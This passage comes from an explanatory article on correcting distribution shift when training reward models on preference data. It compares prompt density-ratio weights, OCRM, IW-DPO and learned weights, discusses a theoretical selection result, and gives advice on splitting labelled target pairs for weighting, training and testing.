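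For this target, the ideal prompt weight would be about 18 for expert prompts and 0 for all others, which would leave roughly 8,600 of the 155,577 pairs. Learned weights can remain substantial for an ordinary question if what the reward model learns from it also applies to expert questions. They may also be high for a careful vote and near zero for a careless one on the same prompt, so the improvement on Expert prompts could come from better labels as much as from better-matched prompts.

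Driss and colleagues didn't include density-ratio weights as a baseline for either target. Four of the seven authors are affiliated with Arena, which collected the training data and benefits if such data becomes more useful. The other three are affiliated with Hiddenweights, which may have a similar interest in data weighting.

Driss and colleagues also proved a result about covariate shift with correct labels, for linear regression with more parameters than training examples. The labels depend on two features, and the second varies less and less in deployment as the training set grows. In this setting, training on all the data leaves an error that never disappears, even after fine-tuning on a small target set, while choosing the right subset of the training data makes the error vanish.

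This result doesn't contradict the theorem that a well-specified model needs no weights, because that theorem assumes enough data to determine the parameters. With too little data, the learner relies on a general preference for small parameters, and the choice of examples affects which features the resulting errors fall on. In the proof, the selected examples are those in which the two features have the same sign, which pushes the remaining error onto the feature that hardly varies in deployment. A density ratio would instead favour examples in which that feature is close to zero. So even under pure covariate shift, the most useful weights for a large network may differ from w(x). The selection result relies on a specially constructed problem and a perfect search over subsets, and selection is no better than using all the data when the two features keep their original distribution.

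### What each method needs

The methods differ most in the information they require from deployment.

| Method | Needed from deployment | Other requirements | What a weight can depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt weights, w(x) | Unlabelled prompts | Enough overlap between the prompts | The prompt |
| OCRM | The current assistant | Probabilities under the model that wrote the old responses | The responses, given the prompt |
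| IW-DPO | Labelled preference pairs | Similar pairs in the training data | The loss or rewards of the whole pair |
| Learned weights | Labelled preference pairs | Differentiation through training | The whole pair and its label |

Prompt weights need the cheapest data, subject to privacy rules about using real prompts, but they can't correct for anything except the prompts.

OCRM needs no new labels, but the developer has to know which model wrote each old response and be able to run that model, which Ackermann and colleagues list as a limitation. Many public preference datasets contain responses from commercial models whose probabilities aren't available, or from a mixture of models that have since been withdrawn. A developer using such data would have to estimate the response ratio as well. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) takes a related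 approach to the difference between human-written and model-written responses, and uses classifiers to score how well each training example matches the human-preferred distribution.

A developer could also combine OCRM with prompt weights by multiplying w(x) by the response ratio. The product would usually vary more than either factor, and the severe flattening in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments suggests there is little room for more variance.

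IW-DPO and learned weights both need labelled pairs that represent deployment. If the target set contains mostly questions from enthusiastic early users, or labels from annotators with unusual tastes, the weights will adapt the model to those people. Pairs used to guide the weights also can't fairly test the result, as the overfitting on Expert prompts shows. A developer with 1,000 labelled pairs might use 250 to guide the weights, train on another 250 and keep 500 for testing. At an accuracy near 75%, those 500 pairs would measure accuracy to within about 4 percentage points, and a comparison of two models on the same pairs would usually be more precise.

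The same 500 test pairs could show whether prompt weights help in a particular case. The developer would train one reward model with w(x) and one without, then compare them on those pairs. A third model, trained with learned weights, would show how much reweighting the old data could help. If learned weights helped and prompt weights didn't, the learned weights would probably reflect information in the responses or labels, or in features of the prompts that the ratio had missed.
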